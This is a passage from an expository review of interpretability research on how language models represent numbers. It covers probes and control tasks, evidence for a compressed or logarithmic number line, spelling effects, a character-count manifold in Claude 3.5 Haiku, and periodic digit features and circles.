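Testing probes on numbers left out of training is a good answer to this objection. Wallace and colleagues found that probes trained on random vectors did no better on new numbers than guessing the average. Kadlčík and colleagues divided the numbers into 20 groups and tested each group with a probe trained on the other 19. When they shuffled the embeddings, so that each number had another number's vector, accuracy fell to zero.

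Probing hidden states takes more care, because the same number has a different vector in every sentence. If 52 occurs in both the training and the test sentences, the probe may just have memorised its value. There are only 90 two-digit numbers, and Zhu and colleagues used 1,000 questions, so nearly all the two-digit numbers in their test set must also have occurred in training. With ten-digit numbers, such repeats were very unlikely.

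Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this kind of memorisation. They gave each word a random label, used the same label every time the word appeared, and trained a probe to predict the labels. Since the labels have nothing to do with language, a probe can succeed only by memorising them. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

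In a test on ELMo vectors, a linear probe scored 97.2% at identifying parts of speech and 71.2% on the control task. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The network gained almost nothing on the real task but memorised far more, which is a reason to prefer simple probes when they do equally well.

### Reading the length or the digits

A probe might also measure something that only correlates with size, such as length. Longer numerals stand for larger numbers, and in a model that tokenizes each digit separately, length is just the number of tokens. This is a serious problem for the R² values in Zhu and colleagues' study. A probe that used only the number of digits, and always predicted the average logarithm for that length, would reach an R² of about 0.99 on their data, but it would come within 1% of the true number only about once in a hundred tries.

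The first layer of Llama 2 7B seems to represent mainly a number's length. The probe gave similar predictions there for numbers of the same length, whatever their digits. By layer 10, its predictions followed the true values closely. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the model first estimates a number from its length and then refines the estimate.

Their control task supports the idea that the hidden states hold more than a number's length. For each question, they drew an unrelated random number with as many digits as the two numbers in the question and trained a probe to predict it, so length was the only clue available. The probes for the real numbers did consistently better, which is much stronger evidence than the high correlations.

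Decoding a number's value with a probe does not show whether the model stores that value or the probe assembles it from separately stored digits. If a hidden state had one entry for each digit of 417, a linear probe could multiply those entries by 100, 10 and 1 and add the results, even if the model never represented the whole number.

One way to test this is to probe for a quantity that doesn't appear in the text. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Structure-Aware Numerical Reasoning in LLaMA 3.1-8B*, Chowdhury, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave the model sequences such as 411, 417, 409 and tried to read the latest change, here −8, from the hidden state at the last number. After the seventh layer, a linear probe reached an R² above 0.8 on sequences it hadn't seen. A control probe for the same change at a much later token had a negative R², meaning it did worse than guessing the average.

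So the probe was not just copying visible digits. It could still have done the subtraction itself, since a linear probe can subtract one stored number from another. To test this, the researchers copied hidden states from these sequences, along with some of the signals that direct the model's attention, into a run on a sequence containing only 100s. When they copied the state at the token where the relevant change was readable, the model became more likely to answer with 100 plus that change. This supports their view that the model had computed the difference by that token.

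### Decodable but unused

A probe may also read information that the model does not use. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) calls this disconnect between the probe and the original model a main limitation of the method.

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, used verb tense to show that a probe can detect information a model doesn't need for its task. They trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only past-tense sentences so that tense could not help. A probe could still tell past from present in one model's sentence vectors 82.2% of the time, compared with 82.4% for a model trained on mixed tenses. Much of the tense information came from the pretrained word vectors that the models started with. With random starting vectors instead, accuracy in a similar test dropped to about 60%.

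Zhu and colleagues also found that probes can read numbers from hidden states that have almost no effect on the model's answer. In Llama 2 7B, a probe could read each number in the question from its last digit and from every later token. To test which of these copies affect the answer, they used Mistral 7B and four-digit sums. They ran the model with 9999 in place of the first number, saved a hidden state from that run, and inserted it at the same place in the original run. This had almost no effect on the answer at tokens between and after the numbers, except at the last token, where the model appears to hold its result.

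Inserting hidden states at the digits did change the answer, but not in the way the probes would suggest. For 5678 + 1234, the model normally answers 6912. By the final 8, the hidden state contains information about the whole number. If the model used that whole value, inserting the state from the 9999 run there should produce 9999 + 1234 = 11233. The model instead answered 6913, as if only the last digit had changed. The other digits behaved in the same way:

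| Digit with the inserted state | Answer | Equivalent sum |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10912 | 9678 + 1234 |
| 6 | 7212 | 5978 + 1234 |
| 7 | 6932 | 5698 + 1234 |
| 8 | 6913 | 5679 + 1234 |

A second intervention gave stronger evidence that the probe's direction affects the size of the model's answer. Zhu and colleagues pushed the hidden states in the direction of the answer probe's weights while the model was writing its answer. In layers 14 to 19, this made the answer larger 73% of the time, far more often than only scaling up the existing hidden state did. But any increase counted as a success. In one example, the answer to 2936 + 3519 went from 6455 to 12515. The test doesn't show that the model calculates with a logarithm, because the researchers didn't predict how much the answer would change.

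In their survey of interpretability research, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) consider probes useful for detecting information but insufficient for causal claims. That limit doesn't matter to someone who only wants to extract a number from a hidden state, because they don't need to know whether the model would have used it.

How well embeddings encode a number's value matters in search, where software compares vectors directly. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 text embedding models, which turn a whole sentence into one vector. Its dataset, EmbedNum-1K, has 1,000 financial questions, each with two answers that differ only in the number. For "Who owns over 15% of the company?", the vector for an answer with a 20% stake should be closer to the question's vector than the vector for an answer with a 5% stake. Across all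 number formats, the models chose correctly only 54% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. Those built on large language models averaged 56%, and older, smaller BERT-type models averaged 51%.

The researchers also trained linear probes to read the number from each answer's vector. They reported that the BERT-type models were easier to decode, although they did worse at retrieval, and concluded that probing is an unreliable guide to performance. The scores behind this comparison can't support it. They are adjusted R² values, which include a correction for the number of entries in the vector:

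adjusted R² = 1 − (1 − R²)(n − 1)/(n − p − 1)

Here n is the number of test answers and p the number of entries. The correction makes sense only when n is well above p. With more entries than answers, the last bracket is negative, so a worse prediction gets a higher score and the score rises above 1, as all 13 reported scores do.

The test set probably had 300 answers, which is 30% of 1,000. If so, the scores convert to ordinary R² values between −0.55 and 0.80 for the BERT-type models and between about 0.67 and 0.87 for those built on large language models. By these values, the models that were better at retrieval were generally easier to decode.

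The study still illustrates that a probe can decode numbers from a model's vectors even when the same model does poorly at using them. For e5-mistral-7b-instruct, the converted R² is about 0.87, but the model chose the right answer only 51.5% of the time on the original set of whole numbers. Some of that R² may come from the topic, since a sentence about a percentage stake already implies a number below 100. The gap probably has more to do with how the software compares sentences. Deng and colleagues changed a shareholding by 1 in an otherwise identical sentence and compared the two vectors from another model, Qwen3-Embedding-8B. Their cosine similarity stayed close to 1. A probe can pick out the small part of the vector that changes with the number, whereas cosine similarity also reflects everything else in the sentence.

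## Whether the number line inside language models is logarithmic

A probe can show that a number's value is recoverable from a model's hidden states, but not how the model spaces numbers. The numbers 10 and 20 are as far apart as 810 and 820 on an evenly spaced line, but as far apart as 410 and 820 on a logarithmic one. Several studies since 2025 report that language models have a logarithmic number line, like the one psychologists have proposed for people. There is good evidence that the line is strongly compressed, at least for numbers in short, simple sentences, but weaker evidence that it follows a logarithm exactly. Part of the pattern may come from how many digits a number has.

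### The direction in which numbers differ most

Principal component analysis (PCA) subtracts the average vector from each vector in a set, then finds the direction w, of length 1, along which the positions w·x have the largest variance. This direction is the first principal component. Each later component is the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to all the earlier ones. Each component accounts for a share of the total variance.

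Unlike a probe, PCA isn't given the numbers' values, so if its first component still puts the numbers in order, size must be one of the main ways their vectors differ. But the vectors can also encode size when the first component doesn't put the numbers in order. Suppose the vectors for 1, 2, 3 and 4 are (1, 10), (2, 0), (3, 10) and (4, 0), with size in the first entry and oddness in the second. The first component then accounts for 96% of the variance, but it mainly separates 1 and 3 from 2 and 4. A probe could read the size perfectly from the first entry, while someone who looked only at the first component would conclude that the model doesn't order numbers.

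### Groups of numbers around powers of ten

AlquBeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025), in *Number Representations in LLMs*, applied PCA to hidden states from six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. (Some papers cite the preprint under its original joint author name, AlquBoj.) They took numbers from groups whose values grow roughly tenfold from one group to the next: 1 to 20, 81 to 120, 981 to 1,020, and so on. Each number appeared at the end of a copying exercise such as "12=12, 1003=1003, 95=95, 104=", and the researchers recorded the hidden state at the last equals sign. They kept only the numbers that the model copied correctly, and reported the layer where the first component explained the most variance.

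They measured order with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the positions along the component are in perfect numerical order and 0 if they are unrelated to it. To measure spacing, they averaged the positions in each group and fitted the steps from one group to the next with the formula

step i = α · βⁱ

Here α sets the overall scale, and β is the ratio of each step to the one before. If a model stored the numbers themselves, the step from 100 to 1,000 would be ten times the step from 10 to 100, so β would be 10. If it stored their logarithms, all the steps would be equal and β would be 1.

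For values of β in between, position grows as a power of the number, and the exponent is the base-10 logarithm of β. If β is 2, each step is twice the previous one, so positions grow like 2ⁱ while the numbers grow like 10ⁱ. Since 2 is about 10 to the power 0.30, position grows like the number to the power 0.30. A number a thousand times as large is then only about eight times as far along the line, so the line is still heavily compressed.

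| β | Relative steps: 10 to 100, 100 to 1,000, 1,000 to 10,000 | Spacing |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1, 10, 100 | Linear |
| 2 | 1, 2, 4 | Power law with exponent 0.30 |
| 1 | 1, 1, 1 | Logarithmic |
| 0.5 | 1, 0.5, 0.25 | More compressed than logarithmic |

The researchers also used partial least squares (PLS), which finds the direction along which positions vary most closely with a target, here the numbers' values. As a control, they repeated the experiment with random letter strings of the same length as the numbers' token sequences.

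| Model | Numbers, PCA: order | β | Letters, PCA: order | β | Numbers, PLS: order | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.45 | 1.21 | 0.93 | 2.62 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.94 | 0.54 | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.78 | 4.65 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.95 | 0.58 | 0.11 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 1.15 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.96 | 1.05 | 0.89 | 0.60 | 0.88 | 14.87 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.41 | 1.14 | 0.56 | 0.16 | 0.93 | 2.00 |
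| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | 0.93 | 1.33 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.91 | 1.93 |

Five of the six models order the numbers well under PCA, and their lines are all strongly compressed. Even a β of 1.33 corresponds to an exponent of only 0.12, though AlQuabeh and colleagues describe the higher values of β as closer to linear spacing. On the same scale, five of the six lines are still compressed under PLS, but less strongly. AlQuabeh and colleagues go further and conclude that PLS hides the compression, because its target is the evenly spaced values. The exception is Mistral, whose β of 14.87 has a standard deviation of 8.28, so the estimate is too imprecise to tell us much.

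The first component of Llama 3.1 8B barely orders the numbers by size, so the model's β of 1.14 has no clear meaning. PLS orders them with a score of 0.93. This resembles the toy example, where size was present but something else varied more.

A more serious problem is that two models order the letter strings with a rank correlation of 0.89, even though the strings have length but no magnitude. In Pythia, their β is almost identical to that of the numbers. Length could explain much of the result for numbers too. If position along the line depended only on the number of digits, groups up to 10,000 would give a rank correlation of 0.97 and a β of about 1, almost the same as a perfectly logarithmic number line.

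The researchers point out that the first component explains more of the variance for numbers (31% to 60%) than for letters (16% to 24%). This is limited support, because the numbers in a group look alike. Most of those around 1,000 begin with 99, 98, 100 or 101, whereas random letter strings of the same length differ in every position. That variety would lower the share explained by length even if the models handled both kinds of string the same way.

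A second experiment asked for people's birth years and the populations of cities and countries, so the prompt didn't contain the number itself. In Llama 3.1 8B, PLS ordered the hidden states at the question mark fairly well for birth years (0.84) and less well for populations (0.63). β was 0.50 for birth years, but this can't be compared with the values above because the researchers divided the answers into four groups instead of using powers of ten. If each group held the same number of people and recent births were more common, the later groups would cover fewer years, and β would fall below 1 even if the number line were evenly spaced.

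### Comparing all the distances at once

Representational similarity analysis uses the whole of each number's vector, whereas PCA reduces it to one position. The researcher measures the distance between every pair of vectors and calculates the rank correlation between these distances and those predicted by each hypothesis. For the pairs 1 and 10, and 90 and 100, a linear number line predicts similar distances of 9 and 10, while a logarithmic one (base 10) predicts 1 and 0.05. If the model's vectors for 90 and 100 are far closer together than those for 1 and 10, this is evidence for the logarithmic line.

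The distances are not independent, since changing the vector for 100 changes every distance from 100. The Mantel test accounts for this by randomly reassigning the vectors to numbers thousands of times and counting how often the shuffled data give a correlation at least as high as the real data.

Cacioli used this method in his study of Weber's law, for which he preregistered his hypotheses and analysis plan. He chose 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000, 19 durations from one second to a year, and 14 distances from a metre to 1,000 kilometres. He put each into five sentences such as "The number 50 is a quantity", averaged the hidden states, and compared the averages in pairs at each of the 16 later layers of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. This gave 96 combinations of model, kind of quantity and layer.

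The logarithmic prediction fitted better than the linear one in all 96 comparisons. In Llama's best layers for numbers, the correlation was 0.93 to 0.96 for logarithmic distances and 0.51 to 0.69 for linear ones. The logarithmic prediction also fitted better in every later layer of another model, Qwen2.5 7B, though the fit was looser. Llama's pattern was just as strong before the training that teaches a model to follow instructions, so it must come from the earlier training on text.

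A logarithmic scale can fit better than a linear one without being exact. For durations, a power law fitted better than the logarithm in 9 of Llama's 16 layers and 4 of Mistral's. For numbers, the best-fitting exponent was about 0.01 in all three models, which is nearly a logarithm. Getting the same value in all three may mean that the fitting procedure had reached its lower limit. In that case, the true spacing could be even more compressed, as it was in three of AlQuabeh's models. Cacioli also notes that his method can't distinguish a logarithm from other smooth curves that flatten out.

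The durations and distances, which account for 64 of the 96 combinations, are weaker evidence than the numbers because they appeared in mixed units, such as "5 minutes" and "2 hours". A model that only placed seconds near minutes and minutes near hours would already produce a roughly logarithmic arrangement. Cacioli's own check supports this suspicion, because equal quantities in different units were less alike than different quantities in the same unit. He had planned to rerun the analysis with a single unit in this case, but he didn't.

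For numbers, the study controls for length better than the letter-string control did. All but one of the 26 numbers are single tokens in Llama, so token count can't explain the distances between them. When Cacioli separated the contributions of log magnitude and digit count, log magnitude accounted for 55% to 63% of the variation in the distances and digit count for 8% to 15%. He also compared the numbers with 26 nouns of matching frequency. The distances between the nouns followed their meanings and had little relation to frequency, so frequent words don't automatically form such a line.

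These controls account for how many digits a number has, but not which digits. Sixteen of the 26 numbers also end in zero, which hides much of the digit structure. A pattern that repeats every ten numbers, such as the digit circles found by Levy and Geva, would hardly show. Cacioli planned to search for repeating patterns only if the three main curves fitted badly. They fitted well, so he never ran the search.

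He then tested whether models with the logarithmic arrangement also compare quantities as people do, using questions such as whether "three dozen" or "twenty-eight" is larger. In Llama, accuracy rose from 75% when the quantities differed by 5% to 89% when one was three times the other. From this he estimated a Weber fraction (the relative difference needed to tell two quantities apart reliably) of 0.20, within the range of 0.10 to 0.25 estimated for people. Of the two models in the original plan, only Llama made human-like comparisons. Mistral's estimate was 0.53, and its accuracy followed the absolute difference more closely than the ratio. Qwen, added later, had an estimate of 0.18, with a confidence interval from 0.04 to 1.53.

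Llama matches people less closely than one would conclude from the single figure. A person with a Weber fraction of 0.20 would do little better than guess when two quantities differ by 5%, and would almost never be wrong when one is three times the other. Llama's accuracy changed much less between those two cases. Its errors probably had other causes too, such as mistakes in converting dozens.

In the interventions described earlier, a push along the magnitude direction affected Llama's comparisons most in early layers, where the logarithmic pattern is weaker. Even there, it changed the answer probabilities by only 2.8 percentage points on average. The contrast between layers was much smaller in Mistral, where the push had 2.9 times the effect of a random push in an early layer and 2.3 times in the layer where the pattern was strongest. Cacioli added this comparison of layers after his planned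 causal test had failed, so it needs to be repeated before anyone relies on it. If this result holds up, models compare numbers using something other than their clearest number line.

### More numbers, and ordinary text

Cacioli's sample has only seven numbers from 100 upwards and few that aren't round. *NumerosityVLM* (2026), a study of how well AI systems count objects in images, fills part of the gap. It applied PCA to the representations of the numbers 1 to 100 in these systems' language models. In the four strongest, all Qwen models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, a logarithmic curve explained about 95% of the variation along the first component, while a straight line explained 73%. Digit count can't account for this, because positions that depended only on the number of digits would give a logarithmic fit of at most 58% over this range.

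Weaker models were less consistent. In the half-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, a logarithmic scale still fitted much better than a straight line, 84% to 45%. In the text part of CLIP, a system that matches images with captions, a straight line fitted better, though neither fit was good. In Vicuna 7B, an older model based on Llama, the first component held 94% of the variance but ordered the numbers poorly (0.49), so most of the variation had little to do with the numbers' size.

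All these experiments place numbers in short, artificial prompts, where little else can vary. Bassi and Tomar (2026), in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, instead used numbers from 5,000 samples of web text. They sorted the numbers by order of magnitude, from single digits up to hundreds of millions, and averaged the hidden states for each order. If the models had a simple number line, these averages should lie along it. In two Gemma 2 models and Qwen3 4B, the first component explained only 40% to 62% of the variance between the averages, and the orders of magnitude did not appear in sequence. When the same method was applied to the column number in a table, one component explained over 90% of the variance.

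Probes could still predict the order of magnitude, with a test R² of 0.54 to 0.69 at their best layers. The disorder probably arises because numbers of different sizes are used differently in real text. Many four-digit numbers are years, for example, so the average vector for thousands may reflect dates more than quantity. Averages for the largest numbers probably also rest on few examples.

*LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) found a similar drop within a single model, Mistral 7B. A linear probe for a number's logarithm reached an R² above 0.998 on artificial prompts, even when the prompts mixed ordinary decimals with scientific notation. On text from scientific papers, R² fell to 0.51. The clear logarithmic line is therefore partly a product of artificial prompts, in which size is almost the only thing that distinguishes the numbers.

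### An apparent dispute over "linear" encoding

The title of Zhu and colleagues' paper, *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, seems to contradict the idea of a logarithmic number line. AlQuabeh's team cites the paper's results mainly as support for uneven spacing, but Cacioli treats the paper as the opposing view. He reconciles it with a logarithmic line by arguing that a smooth logarithmic curve is nearly straight over short stretches, so a linear probe can still succeed.

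A simpler explanation is that "linear" can mean two things. Zhu and colleagues trained their probes to predict the base-2 logarithm of each number. In their title, "linearly" describes how the probe reads the hidden state, not how the numbers are spaced. If one entry of the hidden state held 3 for the number 8, 4 for 16 and 10 for 1,024, the line would be logarithmic, and a linear probe would read the logarithm from it exactly. Their results are compatible with the compressed line and even suggest it.

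These results don't prove that the number line is logarithmic, because a probe that used only the number of digits in each number would also reach a very high R² on the same data, even if the model had no number line. Studies of spacing therefore need PCA or pairwise distances, neither of which is fitted to the values it is supposed to find.

*Pretraining Numerical Frequency and Number-Line in Language Models* applies AlQuabeh's β to nine base models to see whether the compression follows the frequency of numbers in their training text.

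### Numbers as strings of digits

On a rival account, models mix two kinds of similarity, one between quantities and one between spellings. In *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?* (2025), Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues asked six models to rate how similar two numbers are on a scale from 0 to 1. They covered every pair of numbers from 0 to 999, a million comparisons per model. The models, all from 2024, included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two sizes of Llama 3.1. The method needs only the models' answers, so it also works for closed models.

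The researchers tried to predict the ratings from two distances. The first was the Levenshtein or edit distance, the smallest number of characters that someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one string into the other. It is 1 for 100 and 200, and also 1 for 785 and 685. The second was a psychological distance based on logarithms:

d = 1 − exp(−|log x − log y|)

With natural logarithms, this is just 1 minus the ratio of the smaller number to the larger. It gives 0.5 for 100 and 200, 0.5 for 1 and 2, and 0.11 for 800 and 900. (The researchers added a tiny constant to each number so that they could include 0.)

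They repeated the test with each number written as int(785), a programmer's notation for a whole number, or as str(785), the notation for a string of characters. The table shows the share of the variation in the ratings that each distance explained, averaged over the six models.

| How the prompt wrote the numbers | Logarithmic distance alone | Edit distance alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 61% | 21% | 73% |
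| As whole numbers | 65% | 16% | 72% |
| As strings | 41% | 31% | 62% |

Logarithmic distance matters more than edit distance. Adding edit distance to it raises the figure by about 12 percentage points in the plain version, while replacing logarithmic distance with an evenly spaced numerical distance lowers the combined figure from 73% to 57%. The study therefore supports a compressed number line but also finds an effect of spelling, which shrank but did not disappear when the numbers were called whole numbers.

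Spelling mattered more when the numerals were unfamiliar. When the prompt gave the numbers in base 4, which uses only the digits 0 to 3, edit distance explained more of the ratings than logarithmic distance did, for both GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. In base 10, size had mattered far more than spelling for Llama 3.1 70B (78% against 11%).

Ratings are only indirect evidence of a model's hidden states, and "how similar are 100 and 200?" is an ambiguous question, since someone might reasonably answer that they look alike. Marjieh and colleagues therefore trained two linear probes on Llama 3.1 8B's hidden states just before it gave its rating, one for logarithmic distance and one for edit distance. The logarithmic probe's output correlated with logarithmic distance at 0.92, but also with edit distance at 0.39. Some overlap is unavoidable because edit distance also grows as numbers get longer. For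 example, turning 5 into 5,000 takes three insertions.

The mixture can cause errors. In another test, the models had to choose which of two test tubes, at 685 or 791 parts per million, was closer to a required chemical concentration of 785. The right answer is 791, but 685 differs from 785 by only one digit. Llama 3.1 8B chose the wrong number with the similar digits in 37% of such problems, and in 47% when the numbers had five digits. The 70-billion-parameter version did so in 11% and 19%, and GPT-4o in less than 0.5% of each kind. GPT-4o's low rate shows that a model trained on text can largely avoid this confusion.

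Tests for a logarithmic number line need a separate control for spelling. Cacioli tested digit count but not edit distance, and any two of 100, 200, 300, 500 and 700 in his sample differ by a single edit. Adding edit distance as a predictor would show how much of the logarithmic pattern remains after accounting for spelling.

### A quantity that is never written down

One way to avoid spelling altogether is to study a quantity that the text contains but never states. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) does this using text with a fixed line width, as in old emails or source code. The study, done at Anthropic on the company's own Claude 3.5 Haiku, is a rare detailed look inside a commercial model. To predict where a line will break, a model needs the number of characters already in the line, but its input consists only of tokens, which vary in length and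 carry no character counts.

In one example, the lines hold at most 50 characters and the current one has reached 42. The next word fits if it is "tin" but not if it is "aluminum" with a full stop, in which case the model predicts a line break instead.

A linear probe on the hidden states after an early layer predicted the number of characters so far with an R² of 0.985. When the researchers averaged the hidden states for each count from 1 to 150 and applied PCA, they needed six components to capture 95% of the variance. The counts lie along a curve that twists through these six dimensions, though many probing studies would have taken the R² alone as proof of a straight number line. The curve is a one-dimensional manifold, because a single quantity, the count, fixes the position on it.

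Gurnee and colleagues give two reasons why a curve works better for the model than a straight line. First, 150 distinguishable positions on a straight line would need vectors of very different lengths, which these networks handle badly, while a curve can keep neighbouring positions apart with vectors of about equal length. Second, a curve lets the model compare two counts by rotation. Some attention heads, the components that pass information between tokens, rotate the curve for the current count so that it lines up with the curve for the line width when the end of the line is near. Several heads do this with different offsets, and together they estimate how many characters remain.

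The researchers confirmed that the model uses the curve. Erasing the six-dimensional subspace made the model much worse at predicting line breaks but barely affected its predictions of other tokens. In the aluminum example, replacing the part of the hidden states that stood for 42 characters with the average for another count changed whether the model broke the line. This is stronger evidence of use than any of the above studies of written numbers provides.

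The curve also shows something like Weber's law. The researchers split the hidden states into features, directions that are each active for only some inputs, and found ten that respond to the character count. Each responds to a limited range of counts, and the ranges widen as the count grows, so the model distinguishes large counts less precisely. This resembles compression, but the cause may be errors that accumulate along the line, since the model estimates the count largely from the number of tokens and their typical length of about four characters. Precision can fall as the count grows without a logarithmic scale, as Dehaene pointed out for people.

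In *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (February 2026), the company T-Tech looked for the same curve in open models, using 1,000 web documents wrapped into lines of up to 150 characters. GPT-2 models predicted only 12% to 20% of the line breaks. Pythia 410M predicted 64%, although it is much smaller than the largest GPT-2, and Gemma 2 9B predicted 78%. T-Tech suggests that accuracy depends more on how much wrapped text a model was trained on than on its size.

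Models that predicted the breaks well mostly had clear position curves too. The best linear probes reached an R² of 0.79 in Llama 3.1 8B, 0.85 in Qwen3 8B and 0.87 in Gemma 2 9B, compared with 0.36 in GPT-2. The curves were simpler than Claude's and were clearest in somewhat later layers. Three components explained at least 94% of the variance in Llama, Qwen and Gemma. T-Tech did not intervene on the hidden states, so its results don't show that these models use the curve.

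The experiment also didn't measure whether the steps along the curve shrink. In the plane of the first two components, the positions in the three stronger models complete one loop roughly every 155 characters, close to the full width of a line. All the lines had the same maximum width, so the experiment can't show whether the loop would stretch or shrink with a different maximum width.

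## Periodic features and digit-by-digit representation

A blurred, compressed number line cannot separate 417 from 418, yet language models often add three-digit numbers without error, so they must get the exact digits another way. The last digit repeats every ten numbers, so if a model's vectors encode it, some part of them should repeat too. Researchers have found such patterns in almost every model they have examined, and probes designed around these patterns recover most numbers up to 999 exactly. The patterns alone are weaker evidence that a model encodes exact digits, because its vectors can contain them even when no linear probe can read the last digit.

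### Splitting number vectors into waves

Take one entry of the embedding and list its values for the numbers 0 to 999. The discrete Fourier transform expresses this list as a sum of waves, each of which completes a whole number of cycles, k, over the 1,000 numbers. A wave with k cycles repeats every 1000/k numbers, which is its period. Its strength is

F_k = (1/√N) Σ e(n) · exp(−2πikn/N)

Here N is 1,000, e(n) is the entry's value for the number n, and the last factor combines a cosine and a sine wave. If the entry rises and falls in step with the wave, the products add up and F_k is large. Otherwise they mostly cancel. Researchers repeat this for every entry and add the squared magnitudes of F_k to get one spectrum for all the vectors. A Fourier spike is a peak in this spectrum at one period.

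Suppose an entry is 1 for every number that ends in 7 and 0 for all others. It repeats every ten numbers, so it can contain only waves that fit a whole number of cycles into ten. Their periods are 10, 5, 3.3, 2.5 and 2. If m stands for n − 7, the exact sum is

e(n) = 0.1 + 0.2 (cos 36°m + cos 72°m + cos 108°m + cos 144°m) + 0.1 cos 180°m

For n = 17, m is 10 and every cosine is 1, so the total is 0.1 + 0.8 + 0.1 = 1. For n = 8, m is 1, the four cosines in brackets sum to 0, and the last cosine is −1, so the total is 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.

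Any other entry that depends only on the units digit contains waves of the same periods in different proportions. An entry that only distinguishes odd from even numbers contains only the wave of period 2. The tens digit adds nothing to these five waves, because it is constant over each block of ten numbers, and each wave completes whole cycles within a block and so sums to zero. An entry that rises steadily with a number's size consists mostly of long waves.

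In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) found that spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10 are common in the number embeddings of pretrained models.

### One circle for each digit

The cosine and sine of a wave with period 10 give two coordinates, which place the ten digits around a circle, 36 degrees apart:

position of digit t = (cos 36°t, sin 36°t)

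The digit 7 is at 252 degrees on the circle, at the point (−0.31, −0.95). Dividing the angle by 36 and rounding gives the digit. If noise moves the point to (−0.35, −0.80), the angle becomes 246 degrees, and 246/36 is 6.8, which still rounds to 7. Any angular error below 18 degrees leaves the digit unchanged. On the circle, 9 is next to 0, as on a car's odometer.

Levy and Geva arrived at such circles by studying models' arithmetic errors. They observed that a model adding 132 + 238 + 324 + 139, which equals 833, is more likely to answer 633 or 823 than 831 or 834. They tested Llama 3 8B on 5,000 sums of seven numbers with totals below 1,000, and most of its wrong answers were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100. In sums of four to eight numbers, about 80% of the errors were in a single digit of the answer, often not the units digit. GPT-4o made too few errors on such sums, so they gave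 it 15 numbers to add, and most of its errors were also multiples of 10.

They also asked Llama which was larger of two numbers that differed in only one digit. It was right 94% of the time when the units differed, 97% when the tens differed and 92% when the hundreds differed. A model that relied on a blurred number line should be by far the most accurate when the hundreds differ, since those numbers are at least 100 apart.

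Gemini 3.7 Flash, a much newer model, shows a similar pattern. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, Dai and Fan (2026) asked models to count identical items in sequences of increasing length. Past the length at which Gemini 3.7 Flash usually lost count, 32 of its 47 wrong answers were exactly 100 too low. The model reasons in text before it answers, so these errors may have arisen in that text.

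Such errors suggest that models handle digits separately, but they are weak evidence of how the digits are stored, since a child who forgets to carry a 1 also misses by exactly 10. Levy and Geva therefore examined the hidden states. For each digit position, they trained a linear probe to output the digit's point on the circle. On 200 numbers left out of training, the probes together recovered the complete number just over 90% of the time on average in both Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B.

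In Mistral's best layer, the probes recovered every test number. The results were similar for the two models even though Llama represents 417 as a single token with no marked digit boundaries, while Mistral uses a separate token for each digit.

As a control, Levy and Geva repeated the test in other bases. In base 9, for example, 52 becomes 57, meaning five nines and seven units. Probes that could find circles in anything should have succeeded here too, but accuracy in other bases was typically no higher than 0.2. Base 5 gave somewhat higher accuracy, though still far lower than base 10. Some improvement is expected in base 5 because a number's last decimal digit also determines its remainder on division by 5.

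The probe for the whole value almost always failed, but its task was much harder. It used a single circle with 2,000 positions, only 0.18 degrees apart, so it needed to be 200 times as precise as a digit probe. Its failure rules out a precise circle for the whole value, but not a rough one.

The success of the digit probes also does not prove that the model itself arranges digits in circles, because a linear probe could map the ten digits to the right points on a circle even if each had its own unrelated direction in the hidden state. Plots of the hidden states are more direct evidence. When Levy and Geva averaged Llama's layer-5 states by tens digit and plotted the averages along their two main directions of variation, the ten points formed a circle. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* reports a circular layout of digits in Gemma 2 2B, clear at layer 25 but absent at layer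 15.

Baeumel and colleagues found a case where a small model trained on three-digit addition did the task well, but circular probes failed to recover the digits of the result. They concluded that the model encoded the digits in some non-circular form.

### Flipping a digit

To test whether Llama uses the circles, Levy and Geva moved a digit to the opposite side of its circle by reversing the sign of both coordinates. This changes the digit by 5, so flipping the tens digit should turn 375 into 325. They gave the model prompts such as "375 + 0 =", applied the change to the number's hidden state at layer 3, and checked the answer. They did this for each digit of every number from 0 to 999.

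| Digit flipped | Answer exactly as predicted | Answer close to the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Hundreds | 15% | 47% |
| Tens | 10% | 50% |
| Units | 15% | 50% |

An answer counted as "close" if the flipped digit came within roughly 1 of its target. Replacing the number with a random one would give the exact prediction 0.1% of the time, and a push along a straight line, adapted from the method of Zhu and colleagues, gave it less than 1% of the time. The circles therefore influence the answer, but about half the answers were not close.

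Levy and Geva also had to amplify the reversed coordinates strongly, multiplying them by 19, the largest factor at which the model still answered with a number. They suggest that the model may hold other copies of the number, or may already have passed some of the information on before layer 3. The other waves could also interfere. Changing a digit by 5 always changes its parity, but the flip leaves any separate wave of period 2 unchanged. A digit one away from the target would fit that wave better, which might explain some of the near misses. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) later steered the answers of Llama 3.1 8B by resetting several periodic features together, but they also had to amplify those features, by a factor of 10.

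### A probe built from waves

Each number has only one input embedding, which makes it hard to test whether a probe can identify exact numbers. An ordinary classifier learns a separate template for each number, so it has no template for a number left out of training. Kadlčík and colleagues solved this problem by building the templates from waves:

f(x) = (W_out S)ᵀ (W_in x)

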